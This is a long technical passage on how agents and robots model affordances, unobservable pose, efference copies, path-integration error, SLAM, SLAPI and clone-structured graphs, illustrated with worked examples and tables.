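An agent can save effort by modelling only the afforded pairs and treating all others as impossible. Khetarpal and colleagues call the result a partial model, and they bound how much an agent can lose by planning with one that it has estimated from data. If $V^*$ is the value of the best policy and $V^{\hat\pi}$ the value of the policy the agent finds, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

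$$\left\|V^*-V^{\hat\pi}\right\|_\infty \le \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(2\gamma\epsilon+\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|\mathcal{AF}|\,|\Pi|}{\delta}}\right)$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, $\gamma$ the discount on future rewards, $n$ the amount of data, $|\mathcal{AF}|$ the number of afforded pairs, and $|\Pi|$ the number of policies that could be optimal given those pairs. The first term in the brackets comes from differences between intents and actual outcomes, and the second from limited data. A stricter $\epsilon$ shrinks the first term directly and the second by reducing the number of afforded pairs, which leaves less to estimate.

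The bound is more useful for showing how the loss varies than for estimating how large it is. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $R_{\max}=1$, no policy can lose more than 10, but even with unlimited data the bound exceeds 10 once $\epsilon$ is above about 0.028. The formula also doesn't account for leaving out an action that the agent needs. If the only rewarding action is left out because it doesn't match its intent, the remaining pairs can match theirs perfectly while the agent earns nothing.

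The experiments show this second drawback. When agents in a 19-by-19 grid with obstacles had only 25 to 200 short trajectories to learn from, they planned best with an intermediate-sized set of affordances. Larger sets included state-action pairs the agents had little data on, and smaller ones excluded useful actions. With more data, larger sets became better.

Khetarpal and colleagues also timed planning in grids from 7 to 25 squares wide, where actions failed half the time. Planning with affordances was significantly faster, especially in grids wider than 15 squares. Removing impossible moves probably explains little of the speed-up. In an empty 25-by-25 room, only 100 of the 2,500 pairs of square and direction run into a wall, so excluding them removes 4% of the pairs. In a 7-by-7 room the share is 14%, yet the speed-up was greater in large grids. The planner also replaced each action's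 real, unreliable results with the intended ones, which probably saved more time because it left fewer outcomes to consider.

In another experiment, the agent learned its affordances. It moved around a box with a wall down the middle, and a neural network learned to predict which of four intents (moving right, left, up or down) an action would achieve from each position. A second network learned to predict where the agent would end up, but was trained only on moves that the first network predicted would achieve at least one intent. For leftward moves larger than any in training, all five affordance-based models made good predictions, but only one of five ordinary models did. For large moves into the wall, ordinary models predicted that the agent would pass through it, whereas the affordance network ruled the move out.

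This evidence is encouraging but limited to five runs in a very simple world. The programmers also supplied the intents and a test for whether each had been achieved. More importantly for the sensorimotor approach, the network's input was the agent's true position in the box, so affordances here make a world-state model smaller but don't replace it.

### What an agent-centred description saves, and when it fails

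An agent can replace the world state only if the agent-centred description keeps everything that matters to its task. Take an empty room of 10 by 10 squares and an agent that can move forward, turn left or turn right. It has 100 possible positions and 4 headings, so 400 poses. The table compares how many entries it needs for three tasks if it describes its situation by pose or by what it senses around it:

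| Task | Entries by pose | Entries by agent-centred description |
|---|---|---|
| Predict whether a forward move will succeed | 400 | 2 |
| Go to a visible target that can be anywhere | 118,800 | 1,080 |
| Find a charging pad that the agent can't see | 1,600 | 36, but these are not enough |

For the first task, the agent only needs to know whether there is a wall directly ahead. An agent that learns by pose has to learn about each of the 40 wall-facing poses separately, while the agent-centred learner needs to bump into a wall only once.

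For the second task, the first description combines 400 poses with 99 target positions and three actions. The second records only how far ahead or behind and how far left or right the target is, which gives 360 cases, each with three actions. This omits nothing important, because the shortest way to a target in an empty room never runs into a wall. If each side of the room doubles in length, the first table grows to about 1.9 million entries and the second to 4,560. The entries the agent learned in the small room remain correct.

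In 2006 and 2007, the computer scientists George Konidaris and Andrew Barto used this kind of difference to transfer learning between tasks. Their agent has a *problem-space*, which describes the current task fully but may mean nothing in the next one. It also has an *agent-space*, made up of features that keep their meaning across tasks, such as the readings of sensors on its body. Skills and value estimates that the agent learns in agent-space can give it a head start on a new task, and it learns everything specific to that task in problem-space.

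The third task shows why an agent may need both. The pad is in the north-east corner, and the agent senses only whether there is a wall in front, behind, to the left or to the right. It can encounter nine patterns: no wall, one wall in any of four directions, or a corner in any of four orientations. Adding a fourth action, "charge", gives 36 entries, one for each pair of pattern and action. All four corners produce the same patterns, but charging works only in the north-east one.

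If the agent visits the corners equally often, charging succeeds a quarter of the time, so the distance from the intended result is 0.75. With $\epsilon=0.5$, the agent concludes that corners don't allow charging and never tries. With $\epsilon=0.8$, it concludes that they do. If it then always tries to charge when it senses a corner, it can get stuck at the wrong one, because failing doesn't change what it senses. No value of $\epsilon$ solves this, because the affordance depends on a difference between corners that the description leaves out.

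Remembering the last attempt would be enough to get the agent out. It could follow the wall to the next corner and try again, and at worst it would fail three times and travel 27 squares. But unless it also kept track of which corner it was in, it would have to search again each time it needed to recharge.

### Affordances from images and language models

Robots now commonly use affordances as a step between recognising a scene and moving. For these robots, an affordance is often a point or region in a camera image that shows where to grasp or push. According to *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), some systems, such as VAPO, learn these regions from a robot's own unstructured interactions. Others get them from models trained on images and text. MOKA, for example, draws marks on an image and uses a vision-language model to choose points for the robot to act on.

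The second method saves the robot a great deal of practice, but the robot no longer learns how its own movements relate to their results. A model trained on pictures of people lifting pans may recognize a pan's handle without being able to predict whether a particular gripper can hold it. *Embodied Robot Manipulation in the Era of Foundation Models* (2025) notes that such predictions can also be ambiguous and become unreliable in cluttered or unfamiliar scenes. They also don't guarantee that the robot can carry out the action, so it usually still needs a planner and a controller.

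Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues (2026), in *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs*, use a language model to select the actions a situation affords and to predict their results. Their robot arm works at a table and uses ready-made skills, such as picking up the orange block. Querying a language model about every possible action would be slow, and its errors would misdirect the search for a plan, so the affordances restrict the search to actions that are likely to work.

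To cover many tasks at once, they separate intents that depend on the robot's body from intents that depend on the task. The arm can pick up an uncovered block whether it is building a tower or clearing the table. It can place one block inside another only if there happens to be a hollow block of the right size. They call an affordance robust if, for a task drawn at random, the chance that the action misses its intent by $\zeta$ or more is at most $\delta$:

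$$\Pr_{T}\Big(d\big(P_I(\tau \mid s,o,T),\,P_{\text{true}}(\tau \mid s,o,T)\big) \ge \zeta\Big) \le \delta$$

Here $o$ is a skill, $T$ is the task, and $\tau$ is everything that happens while the skill runs, not just the final state. In the tabletop tests, the restricted model left fewer actions to search and earned higher rewards than a full world model.

Filtering out skills that a situation doesn't allow can greatly reduce the number of plans an agent has to consider, because the reduction multiplies with every step. With ten skills and a plan of five steps, there are 100,000 possible sequences, but only 243 if the situation allows three skills at each step. The filter's mistakes also compound. If only one sequence works and the filter wrongly rejects a needed skill 5% of the time, independently at each step, it keeps the correct plan in only about 77% of cases.

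Khetarpal and colleagues tested how serious such mistakes can be by having a simulated arm stack three blocks. They used the simulator itself as the world model, so every prediction was perfect, and varied only the accuracy of the affordances. Wrong affordances still led to catastrophic failures, particularly when the arm had little time to search. The researchers therefore argue that a robot should keep correcting its affordances through experience. They also analyse a search that adapts its model, and show that with a little extra computation it can tolerate missing intents and keep the potential speed-up.

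## Why an unobserved pose causes trouble

The agent looking for a charging pad in a bare room could sense every wall next to it and still not know which corner it was in. Its sensors worked well, but none of them measured its pose.

The agent does not observe the pose of its base. In Laflaquière's simulation, an arm on a hopping base can adopt the same posture anywhere, so every motor reading can be the same before and after a hop. A wheeled robot can count its wheel turns, but this only gives an estimate of how far it has rolled.

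Laflaquière and colleagues treat any part of the body that a naive agent can't control as part of the unknown world. The pose of the base also belongs there, as part of the environment's state $E$ in the law $S=\phi_E(M)$, because the agent can command the base to move but can't read its pose. Every time the base moves, the law changes, and the table the agent learned in the old place may be wrong in the new one.

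### Moving everything at once

The rail agent's reading is $s=f(x-b-m)$. If we shift both the lamp and the base by $c$, the shift cancels out:

$$f\big((x+c)-(b+c)-m\big)=f(x-b-m)$$

Rolling the base by $u$ changes $b$ to $b+u$ in one arrangement and $b+c$ to $b+c+u$ in the other, so the two readings still match. No sequence of arm and base movements can distinguish the two arrangements, so the agent can learn $x-b$ but never $x$ or $b$ alone.

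The agent can find out more about its starting position only if something else stays where it was, such as the ends of the rail. If everything shifts together, no experiment will reveal the difference, but no task depends on it either, so the designer can call the starting position zero.

The same argument works for a robot that moves and turns in three dimensions. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Distributed Invariant EKF SLAM with Point and Object Features*, apply it to SLAM (simultaneous localization and mapping), in which a robot builds a map while keeping track of its own pose on it. Let $R$ be the robot's orientation, $x$ its position and $q$ the position of a landmark. Leaving out noise, the robot observes the landmark at $R^{\top}(q-x)$, which is its position as seen from the robot. Now rotate the whole scene, robot included, by $R_g$ and shift it by $t$:

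$$(R_gR)^{\top}\big((R_gq+t)-(R_gx+t)\big)=R^{\top}(q-x)$$

The robot's measurements of its own movement don't change either, because they are relative to its body. A scene can shift in three directions and rotate about three axes, so six numbers remain unobservable. On a flat floor there are only three, two for position and one for heading. A compass would make the heading observable, because it measures direction relative to something outside the scene.

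A program can still go wrong if it treats these numbers as learnable. Common SLAM methods approximate the equations around the current estimate, and Xu and colleagues note that this can create false information about the unobservable directions. The program's pose estimate then appears more certain than the data justify.

### The lamp's movement or the agent's own

When the lamp moves back from 7 to 6, the rail agent's readings change just as they would if its base rolled forward from 4 to 5.

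Animals have this problem whenever they move their eyes. *A thalamic hub-and-spoke network enables visual perception during action* points out that the image alone isn't enough to tell whether a change came from the environment or from the animal. Yet objects seem to stay still as their images move across the retina, an effect psychologists call visual direction constancy.

The most influential explanation is that the brain keeps a copy of each command it sends to the eye muscles, known as an efference copy. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt gave the idea its best-known form in 1950. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a comparator adds the commanded eye movement $EC$ to the displacement of the image $A$, and attributes the remainder $EA$ to the world:

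$$EA = EC + A$$

With movements to the right as positive, this gives:

| Situation | $EC$ | $A$ | $EA$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The eye turns 10° right and the scene stays still | +10 | −10 | 0 |
| The eye stays still and the scene moves 3° right | 0 | +3 | +3 |
| The eye turns 10° right while the scene moves 3° right | +10 | −7 | +3 |
| A paralysed eye receives a command to turn 10° right | +10 | 0 | +10 |

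The last row matches a nineteenth-century observation. When people with paralysed eyes try to look to one side, the scene seems to jump in that direction.

*The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness* recounts how Von Holst and Mittelstaedt also turned a fly's head upside down and fixed it there with wax. In the light, the fly circled one way or the other at random, but in darkness it moved almost normally. The comparator explains the circling. When such a fly turns 10° right, the image also moves right, so the sum is +20 instead of 0. Turning to follow this apparent movement makes the sum larger still, so the fly keeps circling.

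Bruce Bridgeman and colleagues found in 1975 that when something jumps during an eye movement, people miss displacements of up to 30% of the movement's size. For example, the scene can shift by 3° during a 10° movement without the viewer noticing. If the brain simply did the comparator's addition, the result would be +3° and the viewer should notice the shift.

*Saccadic Suppression of Displacement Does Not Reflect a Saccade-Specific Bias* (Born, 2019) discusses a finding that makes a noisy efference copy a less likely explanation for this. People detect a jump much better if the target is absent when the eye lands and reappears a moment later, so they must have had fairly precise information about where the target should be. Many researchers conclude that the brain assumes a stable world until it has clear evidence of a change.

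Born's own experiments suggest that eye movements alone don't explain why people miss a target's jump. Participants used a mouse to mark where a target had been before it jumped by up to 3°. When the target jumped during an eye movement, the answers formed two clusters, one near the true displacement and one near zero, so people either saw the jump or missed it completely. The same happened when their eyes stayed still and a mask briefly hid the jump. The misses are therefore good evidence against the idea that the brain reports every discrepancy, but not against the idea that it uses an efference copy.

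Another finding is harder to explain with the comparator. An object that people are attending to sometimes seems to jump against a stable background. The comparator adds one number to the displacement of the whole image, so everything should seem to move together. Heiner Deubel and Bridgeman proposed instead that the brain remembers the target of the eye movement and a few objects near it. After the eye lands, the brain looks for them close to where they should be, and if it finds them, the world seems stable. In this theory, the copy only helps estimate gaze direction.

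There is also direct evidence that the brain uses its copy of the movement command. Ostendorf, Liebermann and Ploner (2013), in *A role of the human thalamus in predicting the perceptual consequences*, tested 14 people who had had a stroke in the thalamus, which relays copies of eye-movement commands to the cortex. Six of them judged displacements clearly differently after looking left than after looking right. For whole-body movement, *Investigating distortions in perceptual stability during different self-movements using virtual reality* compares active with passive movement and estimates that the copy reduces errors in perceived stability by about 39%. The copy seems to be one of several useful sources of information.

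A robot can use the same method, but its copy records what it commanded, not what its body did. If the rail agent commands its base to roll forward by 1 but the wheels slip and it rolls only 0.8, the comparator gives $1-0.8=0.2$, which the agent attributes to movement of the lamp. If someone pushes the base, the agent has no command to compare and attributes the whole change to the lamp.

The agent also has to know how a command affects everything it remembers. *Flow Equivariant World Models* (Lillemark, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained networks to predict what appears in a small window that moves over a larger scene of drifting digits. One network kept a map-like memory and shifted it to match each movement of the window. Its mean squared error over the next 20 frames was 0.0041. Another network received the movements as an extra input and had to learn how to use them. Its error was 0.1125,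 about 27 times as large. The memory-shifting method requires exact knowledge of the movements, which a robot with slipping wheels doesn't have.

### Errors that add up

An agent that knows where it started can estimate its pose by adding up its movements, which is called path integration, but each movement adds an error. Georgeon, Vidal and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneous Localization and Active Phenomenon Inference (SLAPI)*, used a cheap wheeled robot that travels about 20 cm at a time, with an error of about 20% (about 4 cm) that it can't measure.

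If the errors from separate moves are independent, they partly cancel, and the typical total error after $n$ moves is $4\sqrt{n}$ cm. If the robot always rolls 4 cm too far, the total error is $4n$ cm.

Errors in heading add up faster, because a wrong turn at the start tilts every later move. Suppose the robot tries to go straight and each move adds an independent heading error with a typical size of $\sigma$ (in radians). For small errors, its typical sideways displacement is

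$$20\,\sigma\,\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)(2n+1)}{6}}\ \text{cm}$$

With $\sigma$ equal to one degree, the results compare as follows:

| Error in each move | After 10 moves (2 m) | After 100 moves (20 m) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 cm in length, independent | 13 cm | 40 cm |
| 4 cm in length, always too far | 40 cm | 4 m |
| 1° in heading, independent | 7 cm | 2 m |
| 1° in heading, always to the same side | 19 cm | 16 m |

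Heading errors matter less than length errors after ten moves, but far more after 100. By then, a robot that always veers to the same side has turned through 100°, although its estimated heading has not changed. *Learning Geometrically-Constrained Hidden Markov Models for Robot Navigation* (2011) describes the effect on a robot's map. When the heading is off by about 90°, the robot confuses movement along one axis with movement along the other, and at about 180° it confuses forwards with backwards.

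A compass prevents this even if it is inaccurate, because an error in one reading doesn't carry over to the next. If the robot took its heading from a compass with independent errors of 5°, its typical sideways error after 100 moves would be only 17 cm. Georgeon and colleagues' robot has a compass of about that accuracy and uses it to correct the drift of a more precise sensor that measures turning.

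Cheung and Vickerstaff (2010), in *Finding the Way with a Noisy Brain*, explain that without a compass, an agent's average progress in the intended direction has a limit, however many steps it takes. Its heading eventually becomes random, so later steps are as likely to take it back as forward. The limit is about 1.3 km for a robot with independent heading errors of 1° every 20 cm, and about 100 m for people walking without a compass.

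Real errors are partly independent and partly biased. *Sources of path integration error in young and aging humans* attributes 50–55% of people's squared error to unbiased noise that accumulates, and about a quarter to misjudging their speed by a constant factor. In *Uncovering persistent biases in human path integration*, Scherer, Müller and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 11 earlier studies and ran their own experiment, in which people followed two sides of a triangle and then had to return to the start. Individuals had lasting biases to the left or right, which nearly disappeared when the researchers averaged over the group. An agent can measure a constant bias, for example by returning to a place it recognises, and then correct for it. It can't correct independent errors this way, because one error doesn't predict the next.

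Georgeon and colleagues' program drops experiences from its short-term spatial memory after ten cycles of interaction. According to the table, if every cycle is a 20 cm move, the error from length alone is 13 to 40 cm by then, which is enough to mistake one object for its neighbour.

### One action with several outcomes

An agent could try to avoid these errors by never adding up its movements and just learning what each action does in each situation it can recognise. This fails if different places look alike. Take a ring of four cells, where the agent sees only the colour of the cell it is in and can step clockwise or anticlockwise:

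| Cell | Colour | Sees after a clockwise step | Sees after an anticlockwise step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | white | red | blue |
| 2 | red | white | white |
| 3 | white | blue | red |
| 4 | blue | white | white |

No step has a random outcome, but the agent can't tell cell 1 from cell 3, so it learns one entry for "white, step clockwise". If it visits both cells equally often, this entry gives red and blue equal probability. The entry for "white, step anticlockwise" is identical, so according to the table, the agent's direction makes no difference on white.

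The error gets worse when the agent combines entries. If it starts on red, steps clockwise and then steps back, it will always see red again, but the table predicts white after the first step and then red or blue with equal probability. The agent therefore fails to learn that one action undoes the other, which it would need for Poincaré's test of whether something has moved. Laflaquière's proof that equal movements of a sensor produce equal sensory changes assumes that every position of the sensor gives a different reading, which rules out this case.

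The table also depends on the agent's habits. If the agent is in cell 1 for nine tenths of the time it spends on white, it will learn that a clockwise step from white leads to red 90% of the time. If it only moves back and forth between cells 1 and 2, it will learn that this step always leads to red, and will be wrong the first time it takes the step from cell 3. More data won't help if the agent keeps behaving the same way, and it can't distinguish a perfectly reliable ring from one with an unreliable motor.

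As on the rail, the agent can fix the table by remembering just one step. If it has just stepped clockwise from red to white, it must be in cell 3. But if the agent can also stand still, any memory of fixed length fails, as in the float/reset problem. The agent does better if it keeps a single note, such as "red is anticlockwise from here", and updates it only when it moves.

This note serves as a position. Together with the colour, it identifies one of the four cells, and the agent updates it from its own movements, as in path integration. It can be a prediction about an action instead of a coordinate, as in a predictive state representation. But the agent needs some such variable, because the same action has different consequences in places that look the same. A sensorimotor contingency is a reliable rule only for an agent that can tell where the rule applies, and on the ring the current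 observation doesn't contain that information. Finding such a variable from experience, and correcting it when it drifts, is a separate problem.

### Tasks that need only local relations

Supporters of the sensorimotor approach can reply that most of what an agent does depends on things nearby. To reach a lamp, grasp a cup or avoid a wall, the agent needs to know where the object is relative to its own body, and it can correct errors by looking again. Georgeon and colleagues' robot circles an object and learns its rough shape without having to reach any particular place.

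A robot may not need to know its position even to travel a long way. *Navigation without localisation* (2017) analyses a robot that repeats a taught route, using vision only to correct its heading. The robot never works out where it is, but its error stays bounded as long as the route keeps curving. On a straight stretch, steering corrects sideways errors but not errors along the path, so these grow. After a bend, errors that were along the path become sideways errors, which the robot can correct. However, someone must first lead the robot along the route.

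Another result suggests that an agent can tolerate a poor estimate of its pose. *ERA* (2026) describes a system that searches simulated buildings for a given type of object, and tests it with uncorrected errors added to the poses it receives. At the highest noise level, the pose was off by an average of 0.96 m and 11.4° at the end of a search, but the system kept 95% of its original success rate. This only partly supports the reply, because the system still used a pose estimate, started each search with an exact pose, and never had to return to a particular place.

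The reply fails when the right action depends on something the agent can't currently sense and its readings don't show which way to go, as when a robot must return to a charging socket in another room. Suppose the robot can detect the socket only from within 30 cm, and each move adds the independent errors from the table, 4 cm in length and 1° in heading. Its typical position error reaches 30 cm after about 23 moves, or 4.6 m. The robot could travel further if it could detect the socket from a greater distance or sense a landmark on the way.

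An agent that knows only what is around it can't take a shortcut between two known places, because it has never experienced the direct path. It also can't search a building without revisiting rooms if the rooms look alike. A robot delivering a parcel to the third of five identical doors must count the doors it passes and subtract one for each door it passes on the way back if it turns round, but it doesn't need coordinates.

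## Recovering pose through interaction

A robot that finds a door by counting the identical doors it passes will stay wrong after one miscount unless it can check the count against something it recognises. A robot that estimates its pose by adding up its own movements has the same problem. Methods for recovering pose differ in what the robot must recognise and how much it must store to recognise it.

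### Estimating pose and map together

SLAM is the standard solution in robotics. The robot needs a map to work out its pose and needs its pose to draw the map, so it estimates both at once. This amounts to the POMDP belief update, with a hidden state that contains the robot's pose and the positions of the landmarks it has seen. After each move, the robot shifts its pose estimate by the movement it measured and increases that estimate's uncertainty. It then compares where the landmarks appear with where they should appear and adjusts its estimates of the pose and landmark positions, changing the least certain ones most.

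Errors still add up while the robot explores new ground, because any error in its pose when it first sees a landmark carries over to the landmark's recorded position. The robot removes most of this error by closing a loop, which means recognising a place it has visited before. Suppose it drives round a block of offices in eight moves and calculates that it is 40 cm east and 24 cm north of its starting point, but its camera shows the door where it started. It can now calculate its total error, but not which moves caused it. If every move was equally likely to be wrong and the heading was right throughout, the best correction shifts each move 5 cm west and 3 cm south. A landmark recorded after the fourth move therefore shifts 20 cm west and 12 cm south.

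Closing a loop is risky where places look alike. A robot that mistakes one door for an identical door it passed earlier will distort its whole map to put both in the same place.

A neural network can learn parts of this process. The network in *Egocentric Spatial Memory* (2018) combines camera views into a top-down map centred on the robot. It also stores descriptions of the places the robot has visited, so it can detect when the robot returns to one and correct errors in the map. But it learned to draw maps under supervision, which a naive agent would not have.

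SLAM builds a map. Georgeon and colleagues point out that SLAM also becomes inaccurate when the robot's movements are imprecise and its sensors return little information.

### A robot that circles an object to find its place

Georgeon and colleagues designed SLAPI for robots of that kind. The "phenomenon" in its name is an object as the robot experiences it through interaction. They wanted to make a robot organise its behaviour around nearby objects, as a companion robot that seems curious would, rather than to make it navigate.

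The robot measures its heading well, using a compass and a turning sensor, but measures its position poorly. Its main sensor is an echo sensor mounted on a head that can turn. The sensor measures distance to within 2 mm, but it detects anything within a cone 70° wide, so an echo from 50 cm away could come from anywhere along an arc about 60 cm long. To narrow down the direction, the robot turns its head in steps of 10° and either takes the middle of the directions that return similar distances or stops where the distance is shortest.

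In each cycle, the program picks an action, such as moving forward, sidestepping or turning by 45°. The robot carries it out until a stopping condition is met. A forward move, for example, ends after one second, on impact, or when light sensors under the robot detect a black line on the floor. The robot then returns the outcome and the information needed to locate that outcome.

The program stores these results in two memories. Egocentric memory holds recent experiences, each with its action, outcome, time and position relative to the robot. When the robot moves, the program shifts these positions the opposite way by the estimated distance. If it estimates that the robot sidestepped 20 cm to the right, it moves an echo stored 50 cm straight ahead to 50 cm ahead and 20 cm to the left. If the robot actually moved 24 cm, the stored echo is 4 cm out of place.

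Allocentric memory is a grid of hexagons fixed to an origin that the robot must be able to recognise later. The program uses the first echo it attaches to the object as this origin, together with the compass direction the head was facing. If the object is convex, the robot gets a similar echo from the same direction only after circling it completely.

The program represents the object as a set of affordances, which here means experiences with a position in this grid, and a confidence $c$ between 0 and 1. When a new echo arrives with an estimated position $p$, the program finds the nearest stored affordance, at $q$. If the two are too far apart, it doesn't attach the echo to this object. Otherwise it calculates a correction, where $q_0$ is the position of the origin affordance:

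$$\text{correction} = \begin{cases} q_0 - p & \text{if the echo matches the origin affordance}\\ c\,(q-p) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The program adds this correction to both the echo's position and the robot's estimate of its own position. It then deletes old affordances near the new one that no longer matter. It raises $c$ each time a tour brings the robot back to the origin affordance.

Suppose a new echo seems to come from (38, 14), in centimetres, and the nearest stored affordance is at (30, 10). The full difference is (−8, −4), and the program applies a share of it that depends on its confidence:

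| Confidence | Shift in the robot's estimated position | Where the program stores the echo |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | (38, 14) |
| 0.25 | (−2, −1) | (36, 13) |
| 0.75 | (−6, −3) | (32, 11) |
| 1 | (−8, −4) | (30, 10) |

On its first tour, the robot treats its estimate of its own position as correct and uses it to map the object's shape. After several tours, it treats the shape as correct and uses it to work out its own position.

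The rule has two weaknesses. First, the nearest stored affordance may come from a different part of the object. If the robot has moved 4 cm too far along the flat side of a box, it will still find a stored echo close to the new one, so the error along that side remains until the robot reaches a corner or the origin. Second, when the robot completes a tour, the program corrects only the robot's current position, whereas SLAM also spreads the correction over the earlier moves. Echoes from the first tour keep their errors until later echoes replace them. As confidence grows, later echoes change the shape less, so an early mistake can become permanent.

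In the demonstration, the shapes were imprecise but good enough to distinguish one moneybox from two standing side by side. This suggests that a robot with coarse sensors can locate itself roughly by moving around an object. Georgeon and colleagues did not measure the errors in position or shape, and they left a more precise evaluation to later work.

The robot's designers also supplied the positions of the sensors on its body, the geometry for combining movements, and a list of behaviours that made it circle any object it found. But Laflaquière's networks had to learn how their motor states were arranged in space.

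SLAPI does reintroduce a map, but only of the area around one object. If someone slides the object 5 cm when confidence is high, the program will treat most of the change as an error in the robot's position. This is harmless while the robot is circling the object, but it would matter if the robot then had to reach a charging socket.

*Artificial Enactive Inference in Three-Dimensional World* (Georgeon, Lurie and Robertson, 2024) formalizes this kind of interaction as the Spatial Enactive Markov Decision Process. The model builds on the enactive decision process introduced in *An Enactive Approach to Autonomous Agent and Robot Learning*. It consists of control loops that an agent carries out in a three-dimensional Euclidean space containing objects. The researchers present it, with a proof-of-concept program and an experiment, as an AI counterpart to Karl Friston's theory that the brain infers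 the causes of its sensorimotor states. Space is built into the model, so an agent based on it can discover objects without having to discover space.

### Several hidden copies of one observation

A compass and a convex object won't help a robot whose surroundings consist of many places that look exactly alike. George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, deal with this case. Their model gives each observation several hidden copies, or clones. Every clone of "white" produces the observation white, but different clones can lead to different places. The program has to learn only how actions lead from one clone to another. Let $C(o)$ be the set of clones of observation $o$. To find the probability of a sequence of observations and actions, the program adds up the probabilities of all the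 clone sequences $k_1,\ldots,k_N$ that could have produced it, with each $k_n$ in $C(o_n)$:

$$\Pr(o_1,a_1,\ldots,a_{N-1},o_N)=\sum_{k_1,\ldots,k_N}\Pr(k_1)\,\prod_{n<N}\Pr(a_n,k_{n+1}\mid k_n)$$

The program uses expectation-maximisation to search for the transition probabilities that make the agent's experience most likely. It alternates between estimating which clone applied at each step and recalculating the probabilities from those estimates.

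The ring has four cells, which are white, red, white and blue in clockwise order. Red and blue need one copy each, and white gets two, A and B. The starting probabilities must be slightly uneven, because otherwise nothing would distinguish A from B. For example, a clockwise step could lead from red to A, from A to blue, from blue to B, and from B to red, each with probability 0.6. In each case, the remaining 0.4 goes to the alternative.

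The agent now circles clockwise. Whenever it sees red, white, blue, the route through A has probability $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, and the route through B has $0.4\times0.4=0.16$. The program therefore attributes the white cell to A with probability $0.36/0.52=0.69$. When the agent sees blue, white, red, the program attributes the white cell to B with the same probability. When the program recalculates the transitions, all four probabilities of 0.6 become 0.69. The next rounds raise them to 0.84, 0.96 and 0.998, so A comes to stand for the white cell after red and B for the white cell after blue.

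This greatly improves the fit. In 100 clockwise steps, the agent leaves a white cell 50 times. With only one state for white, each of these 50 steps has probability one half, so the whole sequence has a probability of about $10^{-15}$. With two copies of that state, the probability is close to 1.

After training, an agent that starts on a white cell gives A and B equal probability. One step clockwise onto blue shows that it was in A. From then on it can tell which cell it is in, even after standing still for a long time. But if the cells were white, red, white and red, no experience could distinguish opposite cells, and one copy of each colour would be enough to predict everything.

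George and colleagues tested the model in a room of 48 cells with only four colours. After 50,000 random steps, it had recovered the layout, apart from a few redundant copies. It also learned a 6-by-8-cell room in which only the places near the walls looked distinctive. In a 9-by-11-cell room, it modelled the edges well but couldn't distinguish a few cells in the middle, where the agent can take many steps without seeing anything new.

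In another test, the agent explored two overlapping rooms separately, and the program joined them into one graph. One room contained a second patch identical to the overlap. While the agent was inside either patch, copies for both places were active, but stepping outside resolved the ambiguity.

The agent received its actions as numbers without meaning, but each number always stood for the same direction in the room, such as north, so the agent never had to work out which way it was facing. In *Space is a latent sequence*, Raju, Guntupalli and colleagues (2022) instead used views and actions relative to the agent. The agent could face four ways, and the model learned four copies of each place, one for each heading. This is strong evidence that sequences of actions and observations can be enough to recover both position and heading, at least in a small world with discrete steps.

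A copy does not always stand for a place. George and colleagues trained the model on repeated runs of four laps round a track, with a reward at the end of the fourth lap. The model learned separate copies of every position for each lap. When an agent always followed one of two fixed routes through a maze, the model learned two sets of copies for the corridor the routes shared. What the copies stand for therefore depends on what the agent needs to predict and on its habits. They match places most closely when the agent explores at random.

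*Differentiable Clone-Structured Causal Graphs* (Nikzad, Sarbishegi and colleagues, 2026) extended the method from ready-made symbols to images. Each cell of its grid worlds had a digit, and each visit showed a new handwritten image of that digit. One network learned to sort the images into types while a clone graph learned the layout. In the largest world, with 87 places and ten digits, the program found every true connection between neighbouring places. In all four worlds, it predicted where an action would lead in at least 97% of cases.

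The accuracy of the map extracted from the model depended on which transitions counted as connections. Counting every transition with a probability above 0.01 gave a map in which between 16% and 44% of the connections were real. Keeping only transitions that the agent made in more than 0.2% of its steps raised this to at least 95%. The actions were again up, down, left and right in a fixed frame, so the problem did not include heading.

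The designer also has to choose the number of copies in advance. In one of these worlds, Nikzad and colleagues gave 20 copies to a digit that filled the interior of a room and 4 to each of the others. This worked as well as giving every digit 20 but required knowing the layout beforehand. An agent with too few copies has to merge places it should keep apart. *Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* describes an agent that adds places to its map as it explores, and tests whether the agent can find its position again after it is moved to a random place.

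A clone graph is a map without coordinates or distances. It shows which places an agent can reach from which others, and by what actions. That is enough to plan a route and to find another when an obstacle blocks the first. Formally, it is a POMDP whose hidden states come from experience instead of from a designer.

### Actions as transformations

In a clone graph, the agent has to learn where "forward" leads from every place separately. Another family of methods assumes that an action has the same effect everywhere. These methods look for a code in which each action is a fixed transformation, such as a shift or a rotation. If $\varphi$ turns a situation $w$ into a code, this requirement is

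$$\varphi(a\cdot w)=a\cdot\varphi(w)$$

Acting and then encoding must give the same result as encoding and then transforming the code. A code with this property is equivariant.

For the ring, we can put the four cells at quarter turns around a circle. A clockwise step then multiplies the code by one matrix, wherever the agent is:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\-1&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\-1\end{pmatrix}$$

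Pak's matrices worked similarly on raw sensor readings, but here a network first has to find a code on which such matrices work.

In *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments*, Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) studied an agent on a plane that wraps round in both directions. Two numbers are enough to give the agent's position, but they proved that a code needs four, two for each circle, if every action is to be a matrix multiplication. A standard network trained on still images used only two of its four available numbers. A network trained on transitions (an image, an action and the next image) could learn the four-number code.

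They also proved that still images can't show what actions do. Photographs of the ring show two white cells, one red cell and one blue cell. The photographs would look the same if the cells were in the opposite order, so they can't show whether a clockwise step from the first white cell leads to red or to blue. To learn that, a program needs transitions labelled with their actions. This is a precise version of the claim that perceiving space requires action, but it is weaker than the one enactive theorists make, because a program can learn from another agent's recorded transitions without ever moving.

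Some actions are not transformations of this kind. Caselles-Dupré and colleagues give the example of eating an item, which the agent can't undo. Walls are also a problem, because a forward step changes the agent's position only if nothing blocks it.

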